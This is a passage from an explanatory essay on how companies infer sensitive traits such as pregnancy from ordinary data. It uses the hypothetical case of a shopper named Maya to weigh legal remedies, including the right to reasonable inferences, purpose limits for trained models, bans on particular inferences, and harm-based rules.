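- **Making the answer key.** In a well-known study, researchers gave online workers a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours in their social media photos. A clinician would combine a questionnaire with interviews, examinations and medical history. Some projects infer one thing from another inference, such as movement from a phone's sensors and then emotion from movement, so errors can compound.
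- **Judging the result.** Developers report an accuracy score, but nobody can say whether 72% is enough to claim that a model detects political views from faces.

*A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023) is similarly sceptical. It argues that both data companies and privacy campaigners have reasons to exaggerate the power of personal data, and that only interested parties ever claimed that Cambridge Analytica's psychological advertising worked. The number of studies can also mislead. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found only seven studies that inferred sexual orientation, and two of them used Friendster.

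Maya's case partly supports both sides. A person either is or isn't pregnant, maternity goods are relevant to pregnancy, and a baby registry gives a model much more reliable training data than a questionnaire about mood. The retailer's model is therefore a poor example of conceptual overfitting, and Solove is right that ordinary receipts can reveal something about health. The broker's guess from her address is closer to what Engelmann and Nissenbaum criticise. Even the retailer's labels could be wrong about three quarters of the time, by the earlier calculation, but an unreliable guess can still harm Maya if a company acts on it.

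Engelmann and Nissenbaum are more convincing on categories. Lawmakers may be unable to list every kind of data that could reveal a pregnancy, but they can still regulate a company that predicts pregnancy, whatever data it used. To do so, they would need to consider more than the type of data. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what conditions it passes. It might be appropriate for the retailer to use Maya's receipts to handle a return, but not to sell a pregnancy list to an insurer.

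### Remedies that do not depend on deletion

Legal scholars have proposed several rules that would still work when a company can make the same guess again. The table applies four of them to the label the retailer gave Maya in September.

| Remedy | Effect on the September label | Law by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to reasonable inferences | The retailer must justify its predictions before making them, and Maya can challenge hers | No |
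| Purpose limits for trained models | The retailer cannot use the model for advertising unless it collected the registry data for that purpose | No. The GDPR limits the purposes for which companies use personal data, but not anonymous models. |
| Bans on particular inferences or uses | The retailer cannot make the label, or cannot use it in certain ways | Yes, but only for some inferences, uses and places |
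| Rules based on harm | The retailer is liable if the label causes an injury that the law recognises | Partly, for example in the FTC's power over unfair practices |

### The right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that European data protection law checks the data that go into an analysis and largely ignores how a company evaluates people. They propose a right covering "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that nobody can easily verify although a company uses them for important decisions. Before making one, a company would have to explain:

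1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an unreasonable inference after the company made it. Maya's retailer would have trouble answering the third question if only a quarter of its labels were correct. An insurer that wanted the labels would also have to answer the second question.

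Mühlhoff objects that a reasonable inference can still do harm. A more accurate pregnancy model, for example, would expose more women. The first two questions partly address this objection, because a regulator could reject an accurate prediction as unacceptable. But someone would then have to decide which predictions are acceptable, and Acxiom alone makes predictions in thousands of categories. Wachter and Mittelstadt also recognise that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

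### Purpose limits for models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose regulating the model itself. In their main example, psychiatric patients let a hospital use anonymised recordings of their voices for research, and the hospital trains a model that predicts depression from speech. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on calls to its hotline. The patients had agreed to medical research, which the callers had no part in. Heise's *AI models*, an interview with the pair, mentions a company that already offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by their voice.

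Under their proposal, a company could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes the training data was collected for. A company that obtained a dataset would also have to prove what those purposes were before training on it. Without this second rule, the insurer could ask for the anonymised recordings and train its own model.

Of the four remedies, this one acts most directly on repeated inference, because it restricts the model that makes the guess, regardless of whether Maya has opted out. If the retailer collected registry data to help friends choose presents, it could not use that data to find other expectant parents. The insurer could not train on the purchased list without showing that the retailer had collected its customers' data for such a use.

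Purpose limits are weak if companies can state their purposes vaguely. A retailer could write "to improve our services and personalise offers" on its registry form, and the registry customers would again have decided for Maya. Regulators would need to reject vague purposes and trace models back to their data, and few companies can do that tracing now. Critics of purpose limits in general also say they prevent unexpected discoveries. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that people will stop volunteering data for research if companies can reuse the results against them.

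According to the University of Oxford's announcement of a talk by the pair, neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act covers the reuse of trained models and anonymised data. Tech Policy Press reports that recent US federal privacy proposals cover inferred data but not a model's ability to produce such data.

### Bans on inferences or uses

The strongest government measures are narrow bans. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that use biometric data such as faces to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The Act would not stop Maya's retailer, because it uses receipts. Colorado's consent rule for sensitive inferences would affect the retailer more directly.

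Other laws restrict how information is used. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which sets out who may receive medical information and what they may do with it. They also note that California, Massachusetts, Michigan and Hawaii bar insurers from asking for customers' credit reports, which insurers elsewhere commonly use. A ban on using an inference still works if a company makes the same inference again.

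Companies can evade a ban on an inference by never recording the inference. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe an insurer that builds the depression model into a larger risk model, which might never store or display a diagnosis. Maya's insurer could likewise use age, postcode and a recent move to predict who will buy life cover, with no field called "pregnancy". A regulator could test whether the model treats expectant parents differently, but would need to know which people are expecting.

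Broad bans would also stop useful work. Ohm (2021), reviewing Solow-Niederman's article in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, notes that she acknowledges inference can be science as well as harm, and leaves some of the hard questions about separating them to later work.

### Rules based on harm

Harm-based rules are meant to separate useful inferences from harmful ones by their results. Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite a 2023 article in which Solove proposed regulating data according to harm and risk instead of sensitivity. Such a rule would apply based on what the retailer or insurer did with Maya's file, regardless of its label. A voucher for prams might be harmless, but a higher premium or a lost job would not be.

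*Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) explains that injury from an inference is hard to prove in US federal courts, because people who sue must show a concrete injury and an inference can affect what happens to someone without any clear moment of harm. The Supreme Court applied this requirement in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which a credit bureau had wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. Of the 8,185 people in the case, only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the false alerts, because a false label that stayed in the company's files was not a concrete injury.

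Maya might meet that test because the retailer sold her label to the insurer, but the stranger who shares her postcode probably would not. Nobody has used the insurer's score for the stranger, and if the insurer later decides not to send her an offer, she will not know that a model was involved.
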